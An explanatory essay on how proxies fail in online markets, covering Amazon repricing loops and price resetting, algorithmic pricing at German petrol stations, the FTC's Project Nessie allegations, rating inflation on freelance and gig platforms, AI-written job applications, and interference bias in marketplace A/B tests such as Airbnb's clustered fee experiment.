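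On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. Someone had apparently corrected profnath's price and left bordeebook's rule running. At one cycle a day, a price of $134.97 would return to the peak in only 51 days.

A maximum price in either seller's repricing software would have stopped this feedback loop, as would a formula tied to an outside figure such as the publisher's list price. Similarly, a delivery deadline based on a lawful speed doesn't shrink when riders hurry. Under a policy described by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, Amazon now surveys prices and avoids highlighting offers that contain errors or are far from competitive benchmarks. A $23 million textbook would probably fail that check, but a price 10 percent too high might pass, especially if the benchmark came from other sellers whose software had also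 raised their prices.

### Raising the price and waiting for rivals

The economist Leon Musolff studied this less visible problem with data from a repricing company. The data include more than 1.3 billion notifications of price changes for about 860,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020. The typical change was two cents, and 78 percent of changes were cuts.

Repricers at first benefited shoppers by lowering prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff reports that sellers lowered their prices by 16.93 percent when they began using a repricer, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. These sellers won the Buy Box more often and made more money, but in Musolff's data the extra profit disappeared after about six weeks.

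Repricing companies responded with a feature called resetting. The software undercuts rivals until the price reaches the seller's minimum, then jumps back to the maximum. If the rivals' software is set to stay just below the cheapest competitor, it follows the price up, and the undercutting starts again. Many sellers reset at about four in the morning, Chicago time, when few people are shopping, so a high price loses few sales. One repricing company advertised nightly resets as a way to raise prices across the competition.

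An example adapted from Musolff shows why this pays. Two sellers have no costs and take turns changing their prices in whole dollars. When the lowest price is p dollars, shoppers buy 20 − p units per turn, all from the cheaper seller. One seller always undercuts by a dollar. The other does the same but goes back to $16 instead of dropping to $4. The lowest price then falls from $15 to $5, stays there for one more turn while the second seller resets, and returns to $15.

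| Sellers' rules | Average lowest price | Combined profit per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Both undercut, after prices reach cost | $0 | $0 |
| One undercuts, the other resets | $9.58 | $88.75 |
| A single seller with no rival | $10.00 | $100.00 |

When one seller resets its price, the pair makes 89 percent of what a monopolist would. The undercutting seller earns $605 over the 12 turns, and the one that resets earns $460. But if it stopped resetting, both would soon earn nothing. Throughout, the Buy Box goes to the cheapest offer on the page.

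Real sellers do raise their prices when competitors raise theirs. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Sellers may choose to reset for reasons that also affect prices, so Musolff compared days when a scheduled reset went through with days when it failed because the company's system was too busy. On days when the reset went through, the seller's own price was about 7.7 percent higher, competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher and the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher. Because system overloads have little to do with demand for a particular product, this is good evidence that resetting itself raised prices.

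If a $100 product became 9.67 percent cheaper through repricing and then 11.4 percent more expensive through resetting, it would end up at $100.63. The two estimates come from different sets of products, so this only indicates that resetting can cancel the earlier benefit. Fisher (2025) claims more broadly that the price cuts produced by real pricing algorithms are short-lived and give way to higher prices. That goes beyond the evidence for Amazon, where Musolff found that price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer. The prediction that these cycles could spread and raise prices significantly comes from a model in which the available software stays the same.

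Bramante ran a field experiment on an online marketplace with a custom-built repricer and found that the commercial programs it competed against were often less sophisticated than expected. Even simple pricing rules could produce collusive behavior under some market conditions.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer a comparison in which the pricing software, according to its developers, learns from its own results. Stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, which gives researchers a nearly complete record and lets competitors see each other's prices immediately. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

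No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, describe the four signs used: the number of price changes a day, the speed of reactions to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. The researchers classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

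A station might adopt software because its manager is unusually good or its market is changing, and either could affect profits even without the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at Shell's headquarters, for instance, should have little to do with conditions on one street. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15 percent on average.

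Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, as they should have if the software raised margins by forecasting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The increase was almost 40 percent compared with markets where none had.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, which is consistent with the software slowly learning not to undercut. When two competing stations both used it, each became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price increase by raising it.

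The toaster sellers show why a fast reaction can discourage price cuts. The first to undercut gains $298 a day until the other reacts, so the gain is $298 if that takes a day but only about a dollar if it takes five minutes. Afterwards, both sellers are left with a lower price. A simple repricer undercuts anyway because it follows a fixed rule, but software that learns from profits may learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

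The weakest part of the study is its guess about which stations adopted the software. The draft used three signs of adoption and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters, compared with 20 percent in the later version. The estimated average effect was 9 percent in the draft and 15 percent later. The estimate for markets where every station adopted changed little, from 38 percent to almost 40, so it deserves more confidence. But nobody outside the companies knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

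### Collusion without an agreement

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms agree on prices, from tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high without an agreement. Most of the evidence that software can learn tacit collusion comes from simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) lists several in which learning programs ended up charging more than the Nash equilibrium price of a one-off game. In some of these simulations, the programs learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then return to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines the same question for learning algorithms that set advertising as well as prices.

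In a simulation, researchers can force one program to cut its price and watch the other respond, but the simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Clark and Ershov note that results vary with the algorithms and how they learn, and that theorists have reached no consensus on whether collusion will emerge. The German data come from a real market, but researchers cannot see the pricing software. Musolff could see the repricers' rules on Amazon, where sellers chose to reset prices and the software did not discover the strategy on its own.

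Prices can also rise without any collusion. In Brown and MacKay's model, some firms change prices faster than others. A slow firm knows that a fast one will respond to any price cut almost at once, so it has less reason to cut. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with better pricing software can start prices rising this way, and that regulators have focused too much on collusion.

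Competition law is hard to apply to pricing software because it depends on finding an agreement. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts such software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, even if the result is a collusive price. That may change if competitors share a program that pools their data, because the supplier could then act as a go-between. By 2023, renters and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, alleging that its software for recommending apartment rents let landlords coordinate. Hotel operators in Las Vegas faced a similar suit.

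Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities find out which petrol stations use which software, and test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. An authority can inspect a pricing rule because it exists in code, unlike an understanding between managers. A test might flag a program that immediately punishes every price cut. But an ordinary promise to match the lowest price produces the same response, so the authority would also have to examine how the program behaves when nobody cuts prices.

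### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon itself used software to drive up prices. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, and a less heavily redacted complaint in November revealed details of an algorithm that Amazon internally called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, quoted by GeekWire, Nessie identified products where it predicted other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase. It raised those prices and, when the other stores followed, kept them high. The FTC puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion and says Amazon considered the project "an incredible success".

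Insurance Journal (2023) reports further allegations. In April 2018 Amazon used Nessie to set prices for more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million, or about $24 each. It paused the software during Prime Day and the holiday season, when the press and customers were paying more attention, then ran it more widely to make up for the pause. Amazon stopped using it in 2019, but in January 2022 an executive, Doug Herrington, asked about bringing back "old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

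Amazon says this "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, a spokesperson said Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. It ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and was scrapped.

Amazon's explanation describes a real problem. When two stores keep undercutting each other, the product of their multipliers is below 1, so their prices spiral down until one store raises its price. But a seller who resets also raises its price, and resetting can push prices well above cost. The two accounts differ on which products Nessie selected and how far it raised their prices. Records showing that it acted only on items selling at a loss would support Amazon. If it also raised prices that were already profitable,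 the FTC's account would be more convincing. The alleged pauses matter too, because unsustainable prices would presumably need fixing just as much on Prime Day, unless Amazon was willing to lose money during a sale.

The complaint treats Nessie as an unfair method of competition and does not depend on an agreement with the other stores. New Jersey's part of the complaint, filed with the FTC (2023), also claims that Amazon presents itself as seeking to be "the Earth's most customer-centric company" while raising prices for reasons unrelated to cost, supply and demand.

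A larger part of the case concerns the Buy Box. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that, according to the FTC, Amazon has since 2015 disqualified a seller's offer from the box if it finds the product at a lower price outside Amazon. Suppose a seller charges $20 on Amazon and $18 on its own website, where it pays no Amazon fees. To get the box back, it can lower its Amazon price or raise its website price. If it would lose money selling at $18 on Amazon, it will raise the website price to $20. The product is then no cheaper outside Amazon, and some shoppers pay $2 more. The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, separate from the $1 billion for Nessie. GeekWire reported that Amazon responded to the lawsuit in 2023 by saying that "the FTC has it backwards" and that it highlights competitively priced offers and matches other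 retailers' low prices.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Rhodes reports that both sides filed their latest answers on November 25, 2026, and that Judge John Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle, without a jury, from March 29, 2027. That date may change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep it, because a California judge called the January date for another trial against Amazon unrealistic.

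## Ratings and written applications that stopped telling good workers from bad

Bordeebook, the Amazon seller that kept charging more than its rival for the same textbook, was apparently counting on its many good ratings to win a buyer. Ratings matter even more when people sell services, because a client can't inspect the work before hiring someone. Platforms can also use ratings to move workers up the search results, offer them jobs first or remove them if their average drops too low. In 2015 an Uber driver with an average of 4.6 stars out of 5 risked losing access to the app.

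Platforms want to tell good workers from bad ones, and they use the average score as a proxy. This works only if good and bad workers get different scores, and on many platforms the differences have become tiny. A draft of *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites findings that nearly 90 percent of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 earned five stars, and that the median eBay seller had 100 percent positive feedback. Even the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent.

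### What a high average can hide

On a hypothetical freelance site, half the workers are good and half are weak. A client compares the latest ratings of one good worker and one weak one, picks the worker rated higher, and tosses a coin if the ratings are equal.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of good workers | 60% fives, 30% fours, 10% threes | 98% fives, 2% fours |
| Ratings of weak workers | 10% fives, 30% fours, 60% threes | 90% fives, 10% fours |
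| Average rating on the site | 4.00 | 4.94 |
| Chance of picking the good worker | 82.5% | 54% |

The average rating has risen by almost a full star, although the workers are exactly as good as before. A client who relies on the ratings now does little better than by choosing at random.

More ratings still help tell good workers from bad, but it takes many more than it used to. In the early years, about four ratings per worker are enough for the gap between good and bad workers' averages to be twice its typical random error. In the later years it takes about 70, and many freelancers never complete that many jobs. If every client gave everyone five stars, no number of ratings would be enough.

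A fixed rating cut-off for removing workers also stops separating good workers from weak ones. In the long run, a minimum average of 4.6 would remove every worker on the early site, where even good workers average 4.5, and nobody on the later one, where even weak workers average 4.9.

### Happier clients or lower standards

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings rose in five online marketplaces. Ratings can rise for good reasons, such as when a platform improves its search, weak workers leave or clients get better at choosing. Filippas, Horton and Golden distinguish this from reputation inflation, in which clients give higher ratings without being more satisfied.

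Filippas and colleagues studied ratings on five marketplaces. The main one is a large online labor market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The other four are a competing labor market, a home-sharing site, a marketplace for short-term rentals of a durable asset, and a service that sends customers a nearby provider. On the main site, the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 percent. Nearly half of the rise in the average came in 2007. Ratings rose among both first-time and experienced employers, so a change in who was hiring can't easily explain the trend.

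The platform also asked clients privately whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other clients. Clients had less reason to exaggerate in these answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether clients had really become happier. About 15 percent answered "definitely not" or "probably not", but fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or fewer in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4 percent publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody praised a worker in private and criticized the same worker in public.

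In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following nine months, the average private score fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. Greater client satisfaction does not easily explain the rise in public ratings.

Nine months is too short a period to explain a nine-year trend, so Filippas and colleagues also used the comments that employers wrote. They trained a statistical model on comments from the early years to predict the number of stars that went with each text, then applied it to later comments. If employers had kept their old standards, the predicted and actual ratings should have risen together. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but predicted ratings reached only 4.25. The share of the increase that the comments don't explain is

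(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90, or about 68 percent.

Estimates of how much of the increase in ratings is due to inflation have changed between versions of the research. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, estimated at least 35 to 45 percent, and Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) estimated more than half. The abstract of the 2022 article attributes "much of" the increase to inflation and gives no percentage, which is the safest summary. A press release for the article, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), quotes Filippas as saying that ratings rise and "it's not because people are more satisfied with what they receive". That goes too far, because the comments also became more positive, and in the 2020 draft this accounts for about a third of the increase.

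The method assumes that a comment means the same thing in 2015 as in 2008. But praise can inflate too, and one employer in the data called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If comments have become more generous, true ratings inflation is larger than the estimate. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, perhaps because they had started to use strong words for smaller problems. But looser use of words should also have lowered the average rating that came with "good job", and that average rose.

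### Why nobody wants to give four stars

Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation with a model of a client who has just received bad work and must choose between a good rating and a bad one. The client gets a benefit b from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the worker's pay on the next job by Δw, and the client bears a share c of that loss, out of sympathy or because the worker might complain. The client tells the truth if

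b > c × Δw.

Some clients mind more than others, so c varies. The loss Δw depends on p, the share of clients who are honest, because employers pay less for a good rating when they know that many good ratings are false. The market settles where

p = F(b / Δw(p)),

and F(x) is the share of clients whose c is below x.

Say good workers succeed at 80 percent of jobs and weak workers at 20 percent, as in one of the draft's illustrations, with equal numbers of each. To put this in dollars, suppose a successful job is worth $100 and a failed one nothing. Employers pay what they expect the work to be worth, given the worker's last rating. Honesty is worth $10 to every client, and c is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

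| Clients who are honest about bad work | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating | Worker's loss from a bad rating | Share of ratings that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $68 | $32 | $36 | 50% |
| 43% | $55 | $32 | $23 | 78% |

Complete honesty can't last in this market. With $36 at stake, only the 28 percent of clients whose c is below 10/36 would give a bad rating. The second row is stable, because 10/23 is 43 percent. There, 78 percent of ratings are good, although only half the jobs went well. A worker with a good rating earns $55, not much more than the $50 an employer would pay for someone chosen at random.

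In the simple version of the model, which has only two possible ratings, a bad rating always means bad work. It harms the worker less as good ratings become less believable, so rating inflation slows. Filippas and colleagues argue that in practice a given low score does more harm over time, which requires a scale with more than two levels. On their main site, four stars was above average in 2007 and far below average in 2016. A client who wants to avoid hurting a worker then has to give five stars for work that used to get four, which raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more damaging.

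This feedback loop causes proxy drift. The average score was once a fair guide to quality, but it became a worse one because people used it to make decisions. This can happen without anyone cheating. A client who gives five stars for mediocre work usually gains nothing except freedom from guilt, whereas drivers who log off together to raise surge prices do it for money.

Uber's star ratings show how far the meaning of a score can shift. A guide to the ratings, quoted in Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*, describes four stars as "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". Uber said it would require riders to explain any rating below five stars. This could help the company find out what went wrong on a trip, but it also makes an honest four-star rating more work than a false five-star one.

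The model predicts less inflation where a bad rating does not hurt an identifiable person. Evidence from wine ratings supports this only in part. *In Vi(vi)no Veritas?* (Janßen and Ribar, 2023) examines more than 5 million English-language reviews on the wine site Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while ratings predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. The increase is much smaller than on the labor market, as the model predicts. But few reviewers can be worried that a bad wine rating will hurt someone, so something besides kindness must also push ratings up. People may copy the ratings they see. The data include at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the older reviews come disproportionately from less popular wines, which makes the trend less certain.

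### What happened when private scores became public

Clients in the labor market answered the private question more candidly. According to undated slides by Filippas, Horton and Golden, the platform found private feedback more informative and "believed they had solved the problem". In March 2015 it announced that it would start showing each worker's average private score to employers. To protect clients, it updated the average only after five new ratings, so a worker usually couldn't tell who had given a low one.

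Private scores began to rise almost immediately, but the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Relative to the scores predicted from the comments, private scores averaged 0.13 points higher over the following months than before the change. This is a small difference on a scale from 0 to 10, but it grew by about 0.01 points a month in the researchers' preferred estimate. According to the 2019 draft, the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the change if inflation continued at the current rate. This projection assumes a constant rate, whereas the public ratings rose fastest at first and then levelled off.

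If clients had inflated their ratings only because they feared an angry worker, hiding their identities should have prevented the inflation. The scores rose anyway, which suggests that many clients did not want to damage someone's chances of finding work, even anonymously. But Filippas and colleagues point out that workers may also have started asking for good private scores once those scores mattered, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase came from guilt and how much from this pressure.

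Under either explanation, it is hard to get honest ratings when they have consequences. Clients can be frank when nothing depends on their answers, but the platform collects ratings to act on them.

### Two repairs and how long they might last

Many platforms already try to prevent retaliation. The labor market hides each side's rating until both have rated or 14 days have passed, and ratings rose anyway. When Airbnb began revealing hosts' and guests' reviews simultaneously, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2 percent, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite. The US Army is stricter and lets a senior rater call no more than half of officers "most qualified". Such a quota is hard to apply on a marketplace, where a client may hire one person a year.

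eBay's usual seller score is the percentage of ratings that are positive, which leaves out dissatisfied buyers who give no feedback, as they often do. Using data eBay already had, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis divided the number of positive ratings by the number of sales, so that a sale without feedback lowers the seller's score.

Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first gets 78 positive ratings and 2 negative ones, and the second gets 45 positive ratings and no negative ones. The first has a public score of 97.5 percent and the second has 100 percent. On the new measure, which divides positive ratings by total sales, the first scores 78 percent and the second 45 percent.

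In an experiment, eBay used this measure to move better sellers up the search results for randomly chosen buyers. Those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again. Their additional spending is stronger evidence of satisfaction than a higher average rating.

The new measure probably worked partly because sellers couldn't see it. If they knew that missing ratings counted against them, they would have good reason to press every buyer for one. Some of this would do no harm, because pestering an unhappy buyer may produce a negative rating. But many buyers would leave a positive rating just to stop the reminders, and missing ratings would then reflect the seller's persistence more than the product. Sellers could also buy from themselves and leave praise, much as ride-hailing drivers invented passengers to collect bonuses.

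The measure could drift even if sellers never found out about it, for example if buyers in general lost interest in leaving feedback. Comparing each seller with others in the same category and year would correct for that. Missing feedback is also less useful as a signal on a site where most people leave ratings, as 81.8 percent of employers did on the labor market.

Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested new rating scales on an online labor market. The platform added a question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording and the possible answers. Some versions described each level in words and offered several degrees of praise. Clients using these scales spread their answers much more widely than clients usually do with star ratings, and the answers were more informative about workers' quality. Such a scale lets a client describe a worker as good without implying that the worker is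 the best available, an opinion that looks like a complaint on a five-star scale where everyone expects five.

The new scale in the test benefited from its novelty, because clients hadn't yet learned which answer a worker needed to stay competitive and workers had had little time to start asking for the top one. Filippas and colleagues expect that extra levels or questions would reduce rating inflation only temporarily, and in their slides they advise platforms against adding levels.

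Written descriptions may, however, stay informative longer than numerical ratings. The labor market's written comments became more positive over the years, but much less so than its star ratings, which suggests that the meanings people give to words change more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the platform never turned those comments into a score. Once a phrase such as "best I have hired" decides who appears at the top of the search results, clients will feel the same pressure to choose it as they do to give high stars. A conclusive test of phrase-based ratings would have to run for years, with the ratings visible on workers' profiles.

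Some platforms could rely less on ratings by measuring part of a worker's performance directly. Janßen and Ribar cite research using Uber trip data which found that riders prefer smoother braking and acceleration, and rate drivers accordingly. Even Uber's very high ratings therefore contain some information. Uber could also measure smooth driving directly, although this wouldn't show whether a driver was rude. No comparable sensor can measure the quality of a logo or a computer program.

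Even when nearly all ratings are positive, the rare bad ones may be very informative once a seller has a long enough record. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) used eBay data to fit a model of how buyers rate sellers. They calculate that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type is above 95 percent. An active eBay shop might make 25 sales in a week, but a freelance programmer may need a year or more, and clients have to choose among programmers well before then.

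### Applications that anyone can write

Employers who can't learn much from ratings can look at what an applicant writes. On the freelance site Freelancer.com, employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes of posting a job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* An application that responded to the details of the job used to suggest that the worker had read and understood the posting.

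A tailored proposal is what economists call a costly signal, which works best when producing it takes a weak worker more effort than a strong one. Suppose a tailored proposal raises a programmer's expected earnings by $15. A strong programmer can write one in $10 worth of time, but a weak one has to research the problem first and needs $30 worth. Only the strong programmer gains by writing one, so employers can treat tailoring as a sign of ability. If a language model can write one for 10 cents, both programmers will send one. The average application improves, as the average rating did, but employers learn less from it about who is good at the work.

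Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether this happened on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job posting, then compared how much employers valued tailoring before and after such tools became common. Stehlík (2025), in *Making talk cheap*, a blog post about the study, explains that it covers coding jobs and that employers had paid a premium for more customized applications. Westover (2025), in *The Economics of AI-Generated Applications*, puts this premium at $26, meaning that an employer would have accepted a bid $26 higher from someone who had written a tailored application.

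In their summaries of the study, Stehlík writes that the premium disappeared, while Westover writes that it fell. Either change is what one would expect if employers had noticed that they could no longer learn much from tailoring. But a comparison over time can't rule out every other cause. The kinds of jobs on the site may have changed in the same period, and so may the employers, some of whom could now do simple coding tasks with the same tools.

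These measurements cover what employers valued. The conclusion that employers began hiring worse programmers comes from a simulation instead, as The Prompt Index's *When Proposals Lose Their Edge* explains. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate what happens when the cost of signalling collapses. In the model, employers hire fewer workers from the top fifth of the ability range and more from the bottom fifth, and price matters more in their choices.

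The simulated result is plausible, but it depends on how well the model captures ability, which no one can observe directly, and on what employers do instead of reading applications. Real employers can look at past work, interview applicants or rehire people they already know. They can also give more weight to ratings, though these help little if nearly every applicant has close to five stars.

A platform could charge workers for each application. With a $2 fee, a worker who wins one job in five pays $10 per job won, and a worker who wins one in fifty pays $100, so weaker applicants would be the first to give up. But this works only if employers can still recognize the stronger ones. If employers choose almost at random among 60 applicants, workers pay an average of about $120 per job won, whatever their ability. Employers could instead pay a few applicants to do a short trial task, which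 would test the work itself, but they would still need a way to choose those few.

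## Marketplace experiments that count shifted bookings as gains

Before launching a new ranking formula or fee, a platform usually tests it on a random half of its users or sellers, leaves the other half with the old version and compares the two groups. Engineers call this an A/B test. If the groups are large, the random split makes them nearly alike in everything else, so any clear difference between them should come from the new version.

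*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities who met for a one-day workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. Managers weigh other costs and benefits besides the test results before a launch, but with so many experiments, a bias in the standard test can affect thousands of decisions.

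The comparison works only if treating one half doesn't affect the other. In a marketplace, the two halves often compete for the same customers, so treating one participant can change the results of others, including those in the comparison group. This effect is called interference.

### A 28 percent lift worth 5 percent

Suppose a holiday-rental site puts a "guest favourite" badge on half of its listings, and each half had been getting 100 bookings a week. Each week, ten guests who would have booked a listing without the badge now book one with it, as do five people who would otherwise have left the site. Listings with the badge now get 115 bookings and the others get 90, so the test shows a lift of 115/90 − 1, or about 28 percent.

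If the site then gives every listing a badge, no listings without badges remain to take bookings from. Each half gains only its five new bookings, and the total rises 5 percent, from 200 to 210.

A simple model shows where the error comes from. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, write a seller's expected result as

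Y = α + βZ + γρ.

Here Z is 1 if the seller gets the change and 0 if not, and ρ is the share of the seller's competitors that get it. For the badge, counting bookings per half, α is 100, β is 25 and γ is −20. During the test, about half of each seller's competitors have a badge, so both groups lose 20 × ½ = 10 bookings to competition. That loss cancels when the team subtracts one group's bookings from the other's, leaving β, or 25 bookings. After a full launch, Z and ρ are both 1, so the gain is β + γ, or 5 bookings.

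The site's goal is more bookings overall, and its proxy is the gap between the two halves. The table compares the badge with two other invented changes. A shorter payment form helps eight more guests finish booking and doesn't affect which listing they choose. A pushy "last chance" warning takes 15 bookings from listings without it and drives three guests away.

| Change | Bookings with it | Bookings without it | Lift in the test | Effect of a full launch |
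|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 115 | 90 | +28% | +5% |
| Shorter payment form | 108 | 100 | +8% | +8% |
| "Last chance" warning | 112 | 85 | +32% | −3% |

A team that launches the change with the largest lift would pick the warning, even though it loses bookings. If the team keeps choosing by lift, it selects for changes that take bookings from the comparison group, even if everyone on the team wants the site to grow.

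Interference can also hide an effect. If a job site gives half of its job seekers a better application tool, nearly every employer receives applications from both groups. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) points out that the test would show no effect on employers, whatever the tool did for them, because there would be no separate groups of employers to compare.

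### Airbnb's experiment on experiments

Holtz and colleagues measured this bias on Airbnb by running two kinds of test side by side. Both tests changed the fee that guests pay Airbnb, which is part of the total price shown in search results. Treated listings got a higher fee than usual, and comparison listings got a lower one. The experiment ran from March 16 to 21, 2019, on about 2.6 million listings.

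The team first grouped listings that guests were likely to compare. Software used the sequences of listings that people had viewed in a single search session to give each listing a position in a 16-dimensional space. Listings that tended to appear in the same sessions were placed close together. A second program split the set in two, then split each part again, and so on, to form a tree. From this tree, the team took nearly 8,000 clusters of at most 1,000 listings each.

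It then randomly assigned a quarter of the clusters to an ordinary test, which picked the higher or lower fee at random for each listing. In the remaining clusters, it picked one fee at random for the whole cluster. A guest comparing similar homes there would mostly see the same fee level, so fewer bookings could move between the higher-fee and lower-fee groups.

Holtz and colleagues found that the higher fee cost 0.345 bookings per listing in the ordinary test and 0.277 in the clustered one. Under a confidentiality agreement with Airbnb, they withheld the size of the fee change and multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio of these figures is meaningful. The share of the ordinary estimate that disappeared with clustering is

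(0.345 − 0.277) / 0.345,

or 19.76 percent before rounding. The margin of error is 9.06 percentage points, which gives a range of about 11 to 29 percent. The real bias is probably larger than the estimate, because no clustering captures every pair of listings that compete. In the badge example, interference makes up 80 percent of the measured gain. Earlier research cited by Holtz and colleagues suggests that ordinary marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100 percent.

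The bias most likely came from guests choosing cheaper listings rather than from hosts responding to competitors, since only 21.3 percent of hosts had looked at another listing in their area in the month before the experiment. Interference also appeared to be worse where homes were plentiful and guests scarce, at 28.65 percent of the ordinary estimate, compared with 12.05 percent where demand was high, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less interference would be expected where demand is high, because when nearly every home sells out, a booking lost to a neighbour is soon replaced.

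The ordinary test overstated the bookings lost to higher fees by about a quarter. A company relying on it would think guests more sensitive to fees than they are, and might set its fee below the most profitable level, though guests would benefit from the lower fee. The experiment measured the test's bias but does not show that Airbnb ever launched a harmful change because of it. Several of the researchers had worked for Airbnb, and the company had the right to review the paper, though it had little to gain from a finding that a standard test is unreliable.

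### Keeping the two groups apart

Randomizing by cluster reduces the bias but makes the result less precise, because all the listings in a cluster get the same random assignment and their bookings tend to rise and fall together. On Airbnb, the clustered test needed three times as many listings as the ordinary one to reach about the same precision. An earlier Airbnb experiment of the same design, which tested a milder change, could not detect interference even with millions of listings. In a simulation by Holtz and Aral (2020), clustering removed as much as 62 percent of the bias but made the estimates vary considerably more.

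A platform can go further and randomize whole cities. Riders in Boston don't compete for cars in Denver, so this removes nearly all interference between the groups, but it leaves few cities to compare. Suppose bookings in each city typically rise or fall by 10 percent for reasons unrelated to the test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5 percent gain, the platform would need about 63 cities in each group. Many platforms don't have that many comparable cities, and a festival or storm in one large city can distort the result.

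Ride-hailing companies often alternate the old and new software over time instead, as Lyft and DiDi did in their dispatch tests, so that all the drivers and riders in an area use the same version at any moment. The main weakness of these switchback experiments is again a shortage of independent units, according to *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026). A two-week test in one city with four-hour blocks has 84 blocks, however many rides each contains. A test that covers several areas is weaker still if they differ greatly in size.

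Switchbacks also need a market that settles quickly. Airbnb's guests often return several times over days or weeks before they book. A guest might see a high fee on Monday, hesitate, and book on Wednesday when the fee is low. The test would credit that booking to the low fee, although the high one had caused the delay. Prices that keep changing may also confuse people. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* concludes that switchbacks are poorly suited to measuring effects on employers or video creators, because those effects take days to appear.

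Another design randomizes buyers and sellers separately and applies the change only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. Holtz and colleagues note that this reduces bias without losing much precision, but some changes can't be tested this way. A host who gets a new pricing tool sets one price for all guests, so the platform can't switch the tool off for half of them.

The best design depends on the marketplace. A dispatch rule affects a whole city within minutes, so it suits a switchback, while a fee on holiday homes suits clusters. The ordinary test remains tempting because it is quick, existing software supports it, and its narrow margin of error makes a biased answer look reliable.

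### Better predictions without more bookings

Before running an A/B test, engineers usually check a new model offline, on past records. They might measure how high it would have ranked the hotel each guest booked. This takes few resources and puts no customers at risk, but it adds another proxy.

In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of Booking.com described lessons from about 150 machine-learning models the travel site had deployed. For some of them, they compared the improvement in offline accuracy with the change in business results, such as the share of visitors who book, in randomized trials. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1, so greater gains in accuracy did not go with greater gains in business value.

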